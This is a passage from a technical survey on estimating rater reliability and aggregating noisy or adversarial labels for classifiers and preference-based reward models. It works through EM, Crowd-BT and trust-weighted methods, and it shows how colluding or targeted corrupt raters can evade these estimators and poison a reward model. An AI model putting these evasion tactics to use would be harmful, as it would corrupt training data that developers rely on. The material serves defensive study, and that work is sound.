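Unlike single labels, repeated labels also contain information about how often raters err. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which 70% of single labels favour one answer. This would happen if that answer were always right and raters erred 30% of the time. It would also happen if the answer were right 70% of the time and raters erred 10% of the time when it was right and about 23% of the time when it was wrong.

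A second label per item narrows the possibilities but still leaves more than one. In another of their examples, which we can call the balanced case, A is the right answer on 70% of items and raters err 20% of the time whichever answer is right. In the lopsided case, A is right on 80% of items, and raters err 24.2% of the time when A is right and 7% when B is right. The observed frequencies are almost the same until a third label is added:

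| Pattern of labels | Balanced case | Lopsided case |
|---|---|---|
| One label, for A | 62% | 62% |
| Two labels, both for A | 46% | 46% |
| Two labels, both for B | 22% | 22% |
| Three labels, all for A | 36.1% | 34.8% |
| Three labels, exactly one for A | 18.2% | 14.3% |

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are both necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates in general, under conditions discussed below. A simple case shows why three are enough. Suppose three raters have different accuracies, and each errs equally often in both directions. Write a₁ for rater 1's rate of right answers minus its rate of wrong ones, and likewise a₂ and a₃. If errors are independent, the rate at which raters 1 and 2 agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is a₁a₂. Call this m₁₂. Then

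a₁² = m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃,

and the learner can observe everything on the right-hand side. If the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three m values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives a₁ = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. With only raters 1 and 2, the learner would know that a₁a₂ = 0.48 but not how to split the product.

The general proof uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Each label has a table with one row for each of the K possible true answers, listing the probability of every response. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number such that any set of that many rows is linearly independent. With r labels per item, the pattern frequencies determine all the tables if their ranks add up to at least 2K + r − 1. For a two-way choice, an informative label has rank 2, so three labels reach the required total of 6, while two labels reach only 4 of the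 required 5. Liu and colleagues use the balanced and lopsided cases to show that two labels can fail, because missing the threshold does not by itself prove that identification is impossible.

The theorem has three conditions:

- Given the true answer, the labels must be independent and have the same error rates. If a developer draws a new rater at random for each label, the labels share the pool's average error rates even when individual raters differ.
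- Each label must be informative, which for a two-way choice means that its probability of being A changes with the true answer. A rater who always chooses B is uninformative. One who is always wrong is perfectly informative, because reversing its answers gives the truth.
- The learner must know the exact frequency of each pattern. Three labels on one item cannot supply this, so a developer has to combine many items on which raters err at similar rates. Telling the balanced case from the lopsided one with about 95% confidence would take roughly 700 items.

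*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) objects to the theorem's second condition, that every rater must be informative on every item, because it fails when a question is so hard that people guess. The paper's own result drops this condition but requires more labels.

Even when all the conditions hold, the data fit equally well if all the right and wrong answers are swapped. The usual remedy is to assume that raters are right more often than not. If 40% of the pool is corrupt in the 73% example, the average accuracy is 43.8%, so a learner that assumes raters are mostly right will estimate average accuracy as 56.2% and accept the wrong answers as true.

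### When errors are linked

The agreement formula fails badly when raters copy one another. Suppose rater 1 is honest and right 90% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. The honest rater agrees with each of them on 58% of items, so m₁₂ and m₁₃ are both 0.16, while m₂₃ is 1. The formula gives the honest rater an accuracy of 58% and the two colluders an accuracy of 100%.

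*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for images that carry several tags, such as "fish" and "water". Three noisy tags are enough to identify the error rates of one of them if the other two are independent given its true value, but not if those two are dependent.

Honest raters with a shared bias make correlated errors too. If they all believe the same false answer on a tenth of the items, adding more votes cannot bring the majority vote's error rate below 10%. Liu and colleagues warn that labels from similarly trained models are also likely to depend on one another.

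Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask what a developer can guarantee if honest raters' errors may be linked in any way. In their model, honest raters are equally accurate, while corrupt raters know the true answer, see all the honest votes and can collude. When the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is a truncated mean. If at most one rater is corrupt, this rule drops one vote for each answer and averages the rest. A 4–1 split for A then becomes a forecast of 100% for A, and a 3–2 split becomes 67%.

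Regret is measured here against an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest votes and knows how those votes are related. Corruption adds a term of order ε/(1 − 2ε) to this regret, where ε is the corrupted share of the panel. The result holds only when ε is below a limit that depends on how accurate the honest raters are. The term does not shrink as the panel grows, so the fast improvement from extra votes in the 73% example depends on independent errors.

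### Random and hidden assignment

If raters can choose their items, colluders can concentrate their votes. Suppose 1,000 raters give 50 labels each, so that 10,000 items receive five labels each. A group with 30 accounts, 3% of the total, has 1,500 labels. That is enough to put three on each of 500 items about a single topic and so decide all the verdicts on that topic. Under random assignment, the same group would hold a majority on about one item in 4,000 and could not choose which.

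For a large pool, the chance that colluders fill more than half of the r places on an item is the probability of more than r/2 successes in r independent trials that each succeed with probability ε:

| Labels per item (r) | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

These figures understate the colluders' influence, because colluders can also win when honest raters make mistakes. In the 73% example with a fifth of the pool corrupt, five-vote panels are wrong on about 35% of items, but colluders hold an outright majority on fewer than 6%. When colluders fill two of the five places, they win if at least one of the three honest raters errs, which happens 61% of the time.

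The assignment must also be hard to predict or evade. A rater who can skip items without limit can keep skipping until a target appears, which in effect lets them choose their items. Raters should not see one another's votes or learn who else is on the panel. Otherwise colluders could vote together only when they have a majority and answer honestly the rest of the time, making them harder to detect. Hiding names cannot fully prevent this, since colluders can compare their questions outside the platform.

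Some preference projects deliberately avoid random assignment. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 professionals who receive prompts according to their expertise and past performance. This probably makes honest labels more accurate, but it can concentrate corruption. One corrupt rater would be about 3% of the team, but 25% of a group of four specialists. Two raters label each prompt independently, then discuss any discrepancies. The discussion may correct mistakes, but the revised labels are no longer independent, so a developer who wants to estimate error rates should keep the originals.

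Another option is to keep only items on which all raters agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) collected three independent labels per preference item and discarded 15% of items because the labels conflicted. If honest raters never erred, a false label would survive this rule only when all three raters were corrupt. At ε = 20%, the probability of a false label surviving would be 0.8%, compared with 10.4% under majority voting. However, a single corrupt rater can remove an item by disagreeing, and 49% of panels would contain at least one corrupt rater. The rule also removes items on which honest people disagree, so the remaining data may make preferences look more uniform than they are.

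### More labels or more items

Money spent on a repeated label could have paid for a label on a new item. By the earlier formula for random error, a label that is right with probability p is worth about (2p − 1)² of a clean one. With 5,000 labels and honest raters who are right 73% of the time, labelling 5,000 items once is worth about 1,060 clean labels, while taking five votes on each of 1,000 items is worth about 560. If a fifth of the pool always answers wrongly, the values fall to about 140 and 96. One label per item is better in both cases because training on many similar items averages out the errors across them.

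This comparison treats new items as free. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in 2008 that the value of repeated labelling depends on the relative cost of a new item and a new label, according to *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017). In the example without corrupt raters, three votes per item become better than one when a new item costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a label, and five become better than three at about 2.5 times. New items might be expensive if, for example, experts have to write the prompts.

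Khetan and colleagues argue that repeated labels are less necessary if each label is recorded with the rater who gave it. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the rater agrees with the model, and then retrains the model with labels weighted using those estimates. Their theorem favours one label per item when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time, assuming that assignment is random, the dataset is large enough and the model can learn the right rule.

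In their image-classification experiments, one label per item was best even when raters were much less accurate. In one simulation, only about a fifth of the raters were reliable and the rest guessed. The new method still did best with one label per item, while a conventional method that judged raters by their agreement with one another improved as the labels per item rose from one to five. One label per item was also best for the new method on real crowdsourced labels for photographs. But guessing is much less harmful than coordinated deception. If corrupt raters mislead the model on some topic, its predictions will agree with them and the raters' estimated accuracy will rise.

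Developers who collect several labels per item can train on all of them or only on the majority label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare the two options for raters who share the same underlying linear rule but choose with some randomness. If the model describes that randomness correctly, the variance of the learned rule's direction shrinks as 1/r with separate labels and as 1/√r with majority labels, where r is the number of labels per item. Ignoring constants, nine labels per item therefore reduce the variance by a factor of about nine with separate labels and three with majority labels. The majority label omits how close each vote was, so only items near an even split remain informative, and these become rarer as r grows.

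Majority verdicts also exaggerate the strength of preferences. If 73% of people prefer A, five-vote panels choose it 87% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on the verdicts learns a score gap of about 1.9 instead of 1.0. In a reward model, the size of this gap influences later training. Cheng, Asi and Duchi found the same kind of distortion in experiments on two real datasets and a partly simulated one, where models trained on majority verdicts also made more classification errors.

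Their theory favours majority verdicts when the model of how raters choose is wrong, for example because some raters are much more consistent than others. In that case, the variance with separate labels stops shrinking as r grows, while the variance with majority verdicts still shrinks as 1/√r. This result does not extend to adversarial raters, because the analysis assumes that every rater is more likely than not to be right on every item. A developer who keeps only the majority verdicts cannot recover the separate labels, so storing the labels leaves both methods available.

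Recent evidence on how to divide the budget comes mainly from other kinds of data. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used collections of emotion labels to measure how much extra votes on an item improve predictions. On one collection, the first additional vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper cautions against treating this as a universal rule.

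*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference comparisons to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated ones improved it steadily. The experiment did not test repeated labels, but it shows that adding items helps little when their labels are poor. One compromise is to label most items once and a random sample three times, then use the sample to estimate error rates. Raters must not be able to tell which items are in the sample, because corrupt raters could then label those items honestly and lie about the rest.

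## Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. If each rater labels many items, and several raters label each item, a developer can estimate how often each rater errs and weight the votes accordingly. The developer needs the right answers to estimate these error rates, and needs the error rates to work out the right answers, so the standard methods estimate both together.

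### The Dawid–Skene model

The problem came up in medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer.

In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has one true answer, which the learner never observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each response for each possible true answer. For a two-way choice, the table has two independent numbers, which are how often the rater says A when A is right and how often the rater says A when B is right. The model assumes that these rates are the same for every item with the same true answer. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once an item's true answer is given, an error by one rater doesn't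 change the probability of an error by another.

Let π_c be the share of items whose true answer is c, and let h_j(x | c) be the probability that rater j responds x when the truth is c. If the raters who labelled an item gave the responses x_j, the probability of that set of responses is

Σ_c π_c · Π_j h_j(x_j | c).

The sum runs over the possible true answers and the product over the raters. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only under conditional independence. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of this expression over all items, and the learner looks for the shares and confusion matrices that maximize it.

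### How much each vote counts

Suppose for now that the learner knows the error rates. In a simplified version, the one-coin model, rater j is right with probability p_j whichever answer is true. If A and B are equally common, the learner gives rater j the weight

ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)),

adds the weights of the votes for A and subtracts the weights of the votes for B. The total is the logarithm of the odds that A is right.

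| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 |

If a 90% rater votes for A and two 60% raters vote for B, the log-odds for A are 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, so A is right with probability 80%. It takes six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater. A rater who guesses at random has no influence. A 20% rater's vote for B is as strong evidence for A as an 80% rater's vote for A.

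A full confusion matrix also captures a rater's bias towards one answer. Suppose a rater says A on 95% of items where A is right, but also on 40% of items where B is right. This rater's vote for A has a weight of ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87, while their vote for B has a weight of ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48.

Always lying is therefore a poor strategy when the raters' accuracies are known. In the earlier example, honest raters were right 73% of the time, a fifth of the pool always gave the wrong answer, and five-vote majorities were right 65% of the time. With the weights above, the learner reverses a liar's vote, so any panel that includes a liar gives the right answer. Only the 33% of panels without a liar can be wrong, and overall accuracy rises to 96%.

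### Fitting the model to four raters

In practice the learner has to estimate the accuracies from the labels. Suppose four raters label ten items as follows:

| Items | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | A | A | B |
| 4, 5 | B | B | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | B |
| 7 | B | B | A | A |
| 8 | A | B | A | B |
| 9 | B | B | B | B |
| 10 | A | B | B | B |

Dawid and Skene fitted their model with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current accuracy estimates to compute the probability that each answer is correct for each item. The maximization step then uses these probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy as the average probability that the rater's labels are right.

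A common starting point is the majority vote, counting a tie as 50% for each answer. Rater 1 agrees with the majority on items 1 to 5 and item 9, is on one side of a tie on items 6, 7 and 8, and disagrees with it on item 10. That gives an accuracy of (6 + 1.5 + 0)/10 = 75%. The same count gives 85% for raters 2 and 3, and 35% for rater 4.

The expectation step then turns these accuracies into weights of 1.10, 1.73, 1.73 and −0.62. On item 10, rater 1's vote for A has a weight of 1.10, and the three votes for B have a total weight of 2.85. The difference of −1.75 means that A has a probability of 15%. After further rounds, assuming the one-coin model and equally common answers, the estimates are:

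| Round | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Probability of A on item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 85% | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 86% | 87% | 80% | 23% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 85% | 75% | 17% | 79% |
| 4 | 97% | 82% | 72% | 12% | 96% |
| Final | 100% | 80% | 70% | 10% | 100% |

The fitted model favors the label that lost a three-to-one vote. Rater 4 almost always disagrees with raters 1 and 2, so the model treats a vote for B from rater 4 as evidence for A. Rater 1 is on the better-supported side of every tie, and the model's estimate of this rater's reliability rises in each round.

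The final estimate is also overconfident. If rater 1's true accuracy were 80%, they would still get all ten items right about 11% of the time, so ten items cannot establish that this rater never errs. Developers often limit extreme estimates for this reason, for example by adding a few imaginary right and wrong answers to each rater's record.

Each round of EM increases the likelihood until the estimates settle, but the likelihood may have several peaks. So different starting values can lead to different answers, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM*.

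### Two solutions that fit equally well

As with the agreement formula, swapping all the right and wrong answers leaves the fit unchanged, so even the highest peak has an equally high counterpart in which every accuracy p_j becomes 1 − p_j. In the four-rater example, the accuracies become 0%, 20%, 30% and 90%, and the model now rates rater 4 as the most accurate. Every label has the same probability in both solutions, because a rater with 80% accuracy says A with probability 0.8 when A is true, and a rater with 20% accuracy says A with the same probability when B is true.

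Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, adopt the usual remedy of assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time. They suggest that a developer could also define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which makes the assumption automatically true. This doesn't help when much of the crowd is corrupt.

The assumption fails at the same corrupted share as majority voting, 31.5% in the 73% example. Weighting makes better use of the labels when the corrupted share is below this limit, but it does not raise the limit.

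The learner can tolerate a larger fraction of lying raters if the developer assumes that most raters beat chance, whatever their average accuracy. If 40% of raters always lie, then 60% beat chance in the correct solution and only 40% do in its twin, where every answer is flipped, so the learner picks the correct one. This rule works for any fraction of liars ε below one half, provided each rater has given enough labels to show whether they do better or worse than chance. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) assumes either an honest majority or a single rater known to be trustworthy. A few verified answers also identify the correct solution, because it gets most of them right and its twin gets most of them wrong.

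### Guarantees and the labels they need

Karger and colleagues replaced EM with a simpler procedure that they could analyse. It counts a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, multiplies each vote by the rater's current reliability, and adds up the results to give each item a score. It then updates each rater's reliability by adding up how well their votes match the items' scores. The starting reliabilities have little effect on the result. When the procedure weights a rater's vote on an item, it uses a reliability calculated only from that rater's other items, so the vote doesn't affect its own weight.

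The guarantee depends on the crowd's quality q, the average of (2p_j − 1)² across raters. q is 1 if every rater is always right, and 0 if every rater guesses. The 73% crowd has q = 0.21. If a fifth of its members are replaced with raters who guess, q falls to 0.17. If the replacements always lie instead, q rises to 0.37, because labels that are consistently wrong are still informative.

The theorem assumes random assignment, a large number of items, an average accuracy above one half and error rates that don't vary between items. With r labels per item and k labels per rater, it also requires

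(r − 1)(k − 1)q² > 1.

For the crowd with q = 0.17, each rater must label at least 10 items if each item gets five labels, and at least 19 if each item gets three. Recruiting more raters does not relax this condition. When Karger and colleagues simulated crowds that did not meet it, extra rounds of their procedure made the answers worse, and majority voting did at least as well.

Once each rater labels at least 1 + 1/q items, (32/q) · ln(2/δ) labels per item are enough for an average error of at most δ. Karger and colleagues also prove that, for q up to 2/3, no method can guarantee this error for every crowd of quality q if it has fewer than (1/2q) · ln(1/2δ) labels per item. At q = 0.17 and δ = 1%, the upper bound is about 1,000 labels per item and the lower bound about 12. The bounds therefore show how the number of labels needed grows as quality falls, but give only a rough idea of the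 number itself. Majority voting can need labels in proportion to 1/q² instead of 1/q, which is about six times as many for this crowd, ignoring constants.

The 1/q rate is the best possible up to a constant, but *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing* (Schmidt and Zdeborová, 2018) identifies conditions under which message-passing procedures of this kind are less accurate than an ideal learner with unlimited computing power.

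Zhang and colleagues keep EM but start it from a better estimate. They divide the raters into three groups, average the labels within each group, and measure how the averages vary together across items. Three groups are enough for the same reason that three labels per item are. They then use a spectral method, based on linear algebra, to estimate each group's average confusion matrix from these correlations. They estimate each rater's own matrix by comparing that rater's labels with another group's average labels. From this starting point, a single round of EM reaches the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors.

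Their condition on labels per item depends on how much information the labels carry. In the one-coin model, a label from a rater with accuracy p contributes (2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.46 for a 73% rater, 1.76 for a 90% rater and zero for one who guesses. To get every item right with high probability, the total per item must exceed an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. A few experts can supply most of that total, even if most raters guess.

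The method also needs enough items to estimate the raters' accuracies. In the one-coin version, the number needed grows as the inverse sixth power of the distance between one half and the accuracy of the third most informative rater. If that rater's accuracy is 60% instead of 90%, the distance is a quarter as large and this factor is 4,096 times as large. The guarantee for full confusion matrices has even stricter requirements.

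Zhang and colleagues' experiments from 2014 suggest that the elaborate start matters less in practice. They measured the share of items that each method got wrong on five crowdsourced datasets:

| Dataset | Majority vote | EM from majority votes | EM from spectral start | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 39.8% |
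| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 31.7% |
| Web search relevance | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 42.9% |

Both versions of EM beat majority voting on all five datasets. Karger and colleagues' procedure did worse than majority voting on four of them, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because real data violate its idealised assumptions. None of these crowds is known to have included a coordinated adversary, so the results measure how well the methods handle ordinary error.

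### Reliability in comparisons

With preference data, the same output may appear in many comparisons, and the goal is usually a score for each output. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. In their model, Crowd-BT, the probability that rater j prefers A to B is

p_j · σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − p_j) · σ(s_B − s_A).

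Rater j reports an ordinary Bradley–Terry choice with probability p_j and the opposite choice otherwise. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a fully reliable rater prefers A 73% of the time, and a rater with p_j = 0.2 prefers it 36% of the time. A rater with p_j = 0.5 prefers A half the time whatever the scores are, so that rater's labels have no effect on the scores.

The learner fits all the scores and each rater's reliability p_j together by maximum likelihood. When comparisons are sparse, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. Because these extra wins and losses are balanced, negating every score and replacing every p_j with 1 − p_j still gives the same fit.

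One number per rater cannot describe every kind of bad rater. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) considers raters whose choices depend on which item is on the left of the screen. Crowd-BT gives such raters a reliability near 0.5 and so loses any information their answers contain. The paper's model estimates how position and other irrelevant features affect each rater's choices, so that the learner can still use the unbiased part of the answers.

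Researchers still build on Crowd-BT and compare new methods with it. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rater quality to a Bradley–Terry model, using a Bayesian formulation that keeps the EM updates simple. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, along with models that multiply the score gap by a separate factor for each rater.

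In a model that multiplies the score gap by a rater-specific factor, a careless rater confuses close pairs but still gets obvious ones right, whereas a Crowd-BT rater with p_j = 0.9 gives the wrong answer at least 10% of the time however large the gap. This affects how much a lie about an obvious pair changes the estimated gap. If A leads by 5 points and a rater chooses B, the gradient of the label's log-likelihood with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.99 under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Under Crowd-BT with p_j = 0.9 it is only 0.05, because the rater's usual error rate already explains the label.

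### Trust values that can turn negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the multiplying approach to reward models. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains simulated robots from comparisons between recorded stretches of movement. It gives rater j a trust value a_j and sets the probability that the rater prefers the first recording to

σ(a_j · ΔR),

where ΔR is the first recording's reward minus the second's. A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 describes a rater who guesses, and a negative value describes one who tends to prefer the worse recording.

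The learner adjusts the reward model and the trust values together by gradient descent. Each label from rater j changes the trust value a_j by an amount proportional to (y − σ(a_j · ΔR)) · ΔR, where y is 1 if the rater preferred the first recording and 0 otherwise. a_j increases when the rater chooses the recording that the reward model scores higher, and decreases otherwise. If a rater guesses, the changes cancel out and a_j stays near zero.

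The reward model stopped learning when trust values grew too large, so Hosseini and colleagues restrict the values to between −1 and 1 and rescale them so that the largest absolute value is 1. They also reduce the influence of raters with trust values near zero.

They tested the method on two manipulation tasks, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area, and two locomotion tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. In the door, sweeping and cheetah tasks, four simulated raters each judged different pairs. Three were reliable, and the fourth either reversed every preference (ε = 25%) or answered at random. They compared the method with PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the damage from individual bad labels. They also compared it with an oracle trained on the true reward.

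With a rater who reversed every preference, the results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Task | TriTrust-PBRL | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | Success rate close to the oracle's | PEBBLE failed to learn the task; RIME and MCP did better than PEBBLE but worse than TriTrust-PBRL |
| Opening a door | High success rate | PEBBLE's success rate fell sharply |
| Running | Higher reward than the other methods, but below the oracle's | PEBBLE's reward fell substantially |

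The adversary's trust value turned negative in all three tasks. TriTrust-PBRL had a smaller advantage with a random rater. It performed about as well as RIME for much of the training on the sweeping task, and about as well as the other methods on the running task.

The walking task used five raters in various combinations and between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. Panels of mostly reliable raters did well with 500 to 1,000 comparisons. With two reliable raters and three who guessed, performance was moderate in that range but high at 10,000. Some panels with adversaries improved sharply at 5,000 comparisons but got worse at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that early mistakes in the reward model misdirected later data collection. When adversaries dominated, performance stayed low regardless of the number of comparisons, and the researchers state that the method needs a reliable majority.

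The need for a majority follows from the same symmetry as before. If ΔR is 2 and a_j is 0.5, the rater prefers the first recording with probability σ(1), or 73%. The probability is the same if ΔR is −2 and a_j is −0.5. Negating the reward and all the trust values therefore fits every comparison equally well, but the robot would learn to do the opposite of what honest raters want. Every trust value starts at 0.01, so the reward model first moves in the direction that most labels support. If most labels come from liars, that direction is wrong, and the trust values then adapt to the wrong reward.

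Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward and the normalised trust values, apart from this reversal and a constant added to all rewards, under two conditions. First, a chain of comparisons must link every recording to every other. Second, a chain of shared comparisons must link all the raters with nonzero trust, and the two recordings in each shared comparison must have different rewards. Their experiments do not meet the second condition, because no two raters judged the same pair. The method still separated the raters, presumably because a single reward network had to explain everyone's choices.

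A developer should not count on this when raters specialise. Suppose one corrupt rater supplies all the comparisons about medical advice and reverses every one. A flexible reward model can fit these labels perfectly by learning the reverse of the truth on that topic, so the rater will get a high trust value. Having other raters judge some of the same pairs would expose the conflict.

Honest raters with minority tastes can also receive negative trust values. Suppose 70% of people always prefer brief answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones. A model with a single reward will assign the second group negative trust and count their votes as support for brief answers. The reward model will then reflect a near-unanimous preference that does not exist. Hosseini and colleagues argue that differences in taste are rarely a concern in robotics, where the goal is usually clear, but acknowledge that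 they arise naturally with language models.

### Raters without a fixed error rate

All these models describe a rater by a few fixed numbers, but an adversary can vary its behavior and use a high reliability score to gain influence.

Colluders who copy one another can mislead EM as well as the agreement formula, without knowing any right answers. Suppose five honest raters are each right 80% of the time, independently, and three colluders all submit the same answer, which they choose by tossing a coin. All eight label a very large number of items. EM, started from majority votes in the one-coin model, gives these estimates:

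| Round | Accuracy of honest raters | Accuracy of colluders | Probability that five honest raters are right when they all oppose the colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| 3 | 67% | 78% | 43% |
| Final | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The model treats the three matching answers as three separate pieces of evidence. This gives the colluders more influence, which moves the estimated truth towards their answers and raises their estimated accuracy further. The estimated truth eventually matches the coin tosses, so the model is right only half the time, while a majority vote would be right 76% of the time. Requiring the average rater to beat chance does not rule out this result, because the average estimated accuracy is 69%.

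A better optimiser would not help either, since the colluders' solution has a higher likelihood than the honest one, even with only two colluders. In that case, EM started from majority votes happens to converge to the honest solution.

Other adversaries can work alone by being accurate almost everywhere. Suppose a corrupt rater is right on 95% of ordinary items but always lies about a topic that accounts for 2% of the data. The rater's overall accuracy is 93%, which gives a weight of 2.60. Honest raters who are right 73% of the time have a weight of 0.99 each. If this rater and four honest ones label each item, and the learner knows everyone's overall accuracy, the panel is right this often:

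| | Ordinary items | Targeted items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 93% | 70% |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 96% | 28% |

On the targeted items, the honest raters win the weighted vote only if all four are right. The lies barely lower the rater's weight, which would have been 2.94 without them. Weighting still raises overall accuracy, so a developer who checks only the average would see an improvement.

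TriTrust-PBRL has a similar weakness, because it also gives each rater a single trust value. On a pair that the reward model scores equally, a label's influence is proportional to the square of the rater's trust value, so a rater with a trust value of 1 has four times the influence of one with a value of 0.5. Hosseini and colleagues list the single value as a limitation and suggest letting trust vary with context.

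Separate scores for each topic would make targeted lies easier to detect, but estimating them takes far more data. If a rater gives 200 labels across 20 topics, each topic has only 10 labels, and an estimate of 73% accuracy has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A developer can also cap the weights, which limits the harm any one rater can do but reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary items.

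A rater can also easily escape a low score if accounts are free. Karger and colleagues note that no tracking method can stop a rater from starting over with a new account, so an adversary can abandon accounts with bad records and keep using those with good ones.

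## Removing raters whose answers look wrong

A developer can delete a suspicious rater's labels instead of giving them less weight. Konstantinov and colleagues' filter does this by comparing how raters' labels would affect training. Other filters use only the answers, and check how well each rater agrees with the rest of the panel. These filters need no verified data, but they can only find unusual raters, some of whom are honest.

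### The agreement matrix

In the one-coin model with independent errors, the rate at which raters i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree is again a_i · a_j, where a_j is rater j's rate of right answers minus their rate of wrong ones. A developer can arrange these differences in a matrix with one row and one column per rater. In the example below, raters 1, 2 and 3 are honest and right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Raters 4 and 5 are each right 60% of the time, but they collude and always give the same answer.

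| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | – | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rater 2 | 0.48 | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rater 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rater 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | – | 1.00 |
| Rater 5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.00 | – |

If raters 4 and 5 had worked independently, their shared entry would have been 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Every entry off the diagonal would then be the product of one number for its row and one for its column, which makes the matrix rank-one. Any two rows would be proportional, with rater 2's entries, for example, three quarters of rater 1's. Raters always agree with themselves, so the diagonal doesn't fit this pattern and the methods ignore it.

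Entries computed from real data are estimates. If raters 1 and 2 share 50 items, their entry of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a small departure from the pattern is weak evidence.

### Trimming extreme comparisons

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses the pattern to estimate reliability when some raters do not follow the one-coin model at all. The method starts with a guess for every a_j and improves the guesses in rounds. To update a_i, it looks at each rater j who shares items with rater i and divides the pair's entry by the current guess for a_j. Each division gives an estimate of a_i, and these estimates are all equal if everyone follows the model and the guesses are right.

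For rater 4 in the example, the estimates from the honest raters are 0.16/0.8, 0.12/0.6 and 0.08/0.4, which all equal 0.2. The estimate from rater 5 is 1/0.2 = 5, which is impossible because a_j cannot exceed 1. The method discards up to F of the highest estimates and up to F of the lowest, then averages the rest. The developer chooses F as an upper limit on how many corrupt raters any one rater shares items with. Even a very false entry then has little effect, because every remaining estimate lies within the range of the honest ones.

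The method recovers every honest rater's reliability if and only if the network of comparisons is (2F + 1)-robust. Each rater appears in this network twice, as a row and as a column of the matrix, and a link joins a row to a column if the two raters share items. Robustness means that for any two non-overlapping groups in the network, at least one has a member with at least 2F + 1 links outside the group. Even if the method discards 2F of the estimates from those links, at least one remains, so the two groups' estimates cannot converge to conflicting values.

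Even if every pair of raters shares items, this condition holds only when F is below about a quarter of the panel. For a sparser network with random links, Ma and Olshevsky put the tolerable share of corrupted raters at roughly 1/(2 log log N). This share falls slowly as the panel grows and is still about 16% for ten billion raters. They note that a 2018 method by Kleindessner and Awasthi tolerates nearly half the raters being corrupted, but its guarantee requires most raters to label most items. The theorem also treats honest raters' entries as exact, so each pair needs many items in common.

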